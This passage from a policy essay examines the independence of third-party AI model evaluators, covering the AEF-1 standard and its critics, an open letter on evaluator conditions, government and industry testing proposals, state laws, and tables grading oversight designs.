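Developers largely decide whether to have an outside evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate". Anthropic's chief executive acknowledged a similar limit to the company's own reports in a September essay, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

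Several evaluators, including METR and Transluce, have begun to use AEF-1, a standard for evaluator independence. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the network of outside evaluators that published the standard in December 2025. AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest.

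Joe Bak-Coleman has criticised the Forum in two posts. In the first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argued that people move freely between its twelve member organisations and the AI industry, and that many of the members grew with funding from donors connected with effective altruism. Evaluators with the same donors and overlapping staff are less independent of one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Shared donors don't necessarily make evaluators lenient towards developers, since donors who fear an AI catastrophe might prefer alarming results.

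People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and on 3 December 2026 he published a second post about its gaps. The standard's employment question covers only current work for the developer or its direct competitors, so it does not cover past consulting. One co-author of a Transluce evaluation that covered OpenAI's GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI, which had credited them as a contributor to its own report on that model. The medical journal *JAMA* and the science journal *PNAS* ask about recent as well as current interests, and *PNAS* asks about the past four years.

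AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the competitor held. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panelist with ties to a company that sells a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Bak-Coleman adds that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 doesn't address an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

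Most of these gaps would be easy to close, and the Forum should close them. The exception is the hope of future access, which probably matters most. Gujarat's auditors also worked under rules meant to protect their independence, but the plants still decided who got the next job, and 29% of readings were false passes. A longer disclosure form wouldn't have changed that. Readers may not make much use of disclosures either, since warnings about a chatbot barely changed its influence in the earlier experiment.

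In September 2026 the Forum asked for more than disclosure in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, whose signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want evaluators to have funding that continues after unflattering results, and some protection against retaliatory lawsuits. They say payment must never depend on the findings, and companies must let evaluators publish findings and evidence, removing only certain kinds of sensitive information for a limited time. These terms would have helped readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic, who couldn't see most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But companies would still choose their evaluators, and none of the letter's five conditions requires them to fix the problems an evaluator finds.

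In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed giving the government a larger role. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that leading models would have to be tested by government agencies or by organisations those agencies license. The government could block a model's release, or even its use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents.

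The power to block a model would give companies a strong reason to respond to bad results. Licensing the testers is a weaker safeguard. Gujarat licensed its auditors and could revoke their certificates, yet they passed about two thirds of the readings that were over the limit. If a developer could choose and pay any licensed tester, testers would have much the same reason to be lenient as those auditors did. It is unclear from the report of Amodei's proposal who would pay the testers or whether their results would be public.

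California is also relying partly on official recognition of evaluators. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in September the governor signed one law setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of evaluators. A group of experts was to advise him in November on whether to require evaluators inside the leading companies. The Massachusetts Senate passed a requirement for independent tests of the most capable models, but the House version of the bill does not include this requirement, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The two chambers have until 5 January to agree.

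Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were talking in September about an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that American brokerage firms pay for and that can fine them. Such a body could pool developers' money and assign the testers itself, which would resemble the Gujarat reform, except that the plants in Gujarat did not run the fund. The body's independence would depend largely on whether the developers could appoint its leaders or cut its budget.

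Elon Musk suggested instead that the leading companies test one another's models. Competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults. But they also have a motive to exaggerate those faults, or to be lenient if they expect leniency in return.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit that belongs to the Forum, has warned that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. Its advice, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change much. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Employers could judge for themselves whether the law covered their tools, so nobody could tell which of those without published audits were breaking it. A requirement to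 disclose bad results has little effect if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them.

Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's governance lab, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants channels for telling outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix the faults. The Belfer Center study reached a similar conclusion after comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and for checking that repairs work.

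| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Must bad results come out? | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 and the Forum's letter | The developer | Open, but pay can't depend on findings | Yes under the letter, with temporary redactions | No |
| Bogen's advice | Open | Open | Outsiders should hear of failed checks | Yes, the developer must fix faults |
| Industry standards body | Undecided | Undecided, probably developers | Undecided | Undecided |
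| Amodei's proposal | The government, or possibly the developer from a licensed list | Unspecified | Serious incidents must; test results unspecified | The government could block the model |

None of these proposals clearly combines random assignment, central payment and repeat tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest, proposing a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and fund them. A trial could start with systems that are easier to test than the most advanced models. For example, a state could randomly assign testers to the AI tools its schools are considering, pay the testers from a fixed fee charged to vendors, and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

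Observers may overrule unfavourable evidence, keep it to themselves or never receive it. The table below shows which of these failures each design addresses. It grades the support for a design as strong if a randomised trial in a real market found a large effect, moderate if several experiments or a good natural comparison support it, and weak if the support is indirect or easy to explain in other ways. All the grades rest on evidence from outside AI safety, so they may be too generous for AI.

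| Design | Failure it addresses | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators judge before seeing others' verdicts | Overruled, and partly unspoken | Blind forecasts and quiz experiments | Moderate |
| Hide the names of famous backers | Overruled | Trials in peer review, with small effects | Moderate |
| Disclose evaluators' conflicts of interest | Overruled | Warnings about chatbots, which barely changed their influence | Weak |
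| Reward people who expose a false claim | Unspoken | Fraud cases in health care and other industries | Weak to moderate |
| Assign evaluators at random, pay them centrally and repeat their tests | Never received | Gujarat experiment | Strong as a package, unknown for each part |
| Have users pay the evaluator | Never received | S&P's ratings before and after 1974 | Moderate for less generous results, disputed for accuracy |
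| Add a competitor that users pay | Never received | S&P's ratings after Egan-Jones began coverage | Weak to moderate |
| Add competitors that the maker pays | None reliably | Conflicting studies of Fitch | Mixed, with possible harm |
| Require publication of bad results | Never received, though readers may then overrule them | Cascade models; New York's hiring law shows how companies can avoid it | Weak |
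| Require a response to bad results | Overruled, when the developer is the one ignoring them | Gujarat's dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties | Weak |
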